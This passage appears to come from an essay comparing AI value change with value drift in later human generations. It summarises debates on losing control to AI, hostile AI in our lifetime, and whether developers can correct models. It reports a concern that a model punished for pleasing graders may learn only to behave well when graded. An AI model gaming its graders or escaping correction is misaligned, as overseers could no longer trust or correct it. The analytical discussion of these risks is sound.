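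Garfinkel suggests more precise versions of the worry. People might lose control even over their own lives, as in *The Matrix*. They might be unusually unhappy with the world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and decide its future deliberately. Missing that chance would be bad only if people would have used it to choose something better than what happened otherwise. Any of these could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. One reader added that AI might be the last such chance as well as the first, because something else would then be in control permanently.

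These points weaken the claim that AI would take away something we now have, but they don't make the possible outcomes equally good. Garfinkel distinguishes whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome from whether the outcome will be worse. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers, and he considers AI a natural focus for anyone who fears that future agents will have very different and bad values.

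### Comparing AIs with later humans

| | Later humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Usually decades or centuries | Large changes within one training run |
| Biology | Inherited drives that limit what most people come to want, unless people edit them | None, except in ems |
| Culture | Learned from relatives and neighbours | Learned from human writing, then altered by reward |
| Correction | Adults can teach and argue, but can't rewrite a child | Developers can inspect, retrain or withdraw a model while they still control it |

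Hanson doesn't see why calendar years should matter. If an AI civilisation goes through as many events in ten years as ours does in a thousand, he would treat the two periods as equivalent. That is reasonable for someone with impersonal values, since a worthless future is no better for arriving later. But a person alive today has a self-interested reason to care about the timing. One of Hanson's readers observed that remote descendants can't kill us, because we will already be dead, while a hostile AI could exist in our lifetime.

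Speed also affects how often people can intervene. A society that needs a year to notice a bad change and respond gets 250 chances in ten human generations, but only two if AIs change as much in two years. Barnett and colleagues expect more chances than that, because there are many degrees of power between a helpless machine and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. They think developers will be able to correct AIs throughout that range, as they have corrected successive chatbots.

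Whether that works depends partly on whether developers can tell that a correction succeeded. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a model for trying to please graders may only teach it what graders reward in that situation. Parents have the same trouble with a child who behaves only when they are in the room, but they can usually count on the child sharing most of their feelings.

Biology is probably the most important remaining difference. Hanson thinks culture already makes people very pliable, and that genetic engineering and direct changes to ems' brains will make our descendants more so. Garfinkel agrees that culture can vary a great deal, but believes human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values, which AIs need not have. Most children everywhere come to want friends, play and affection, even though their parents disagree about much else. This gives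 us better grounds for trusting our grandchildren than for trusting an unfamiliar machine. Those grounds are much weaker for people who have redesigned their own brains, and an em might deserve more trust than such people.

AIs and our human descendants differ less in culture than people tend to think, because today's AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing. It is unclear how much of what these AIs absorb will still guide them after further training and once they have much more power.

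None of these differences depends on metaethics. A realist and an anti-realist can agree that infants inherit a liking for company, that machines change quickly, and that a model may behave well only for its grader. Metaethics might affect how much someone trusts human values to improve, because a realist who thinks reflection leads to moral truth has another reason to trust people who reflect. But that reason applies equally to AIs that reflect, and Hanson doubts that reflection drives much of the change in either case. If he is right that our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, then, as Carlsmith notes, such a realist must conclude that those values really are horrifying.
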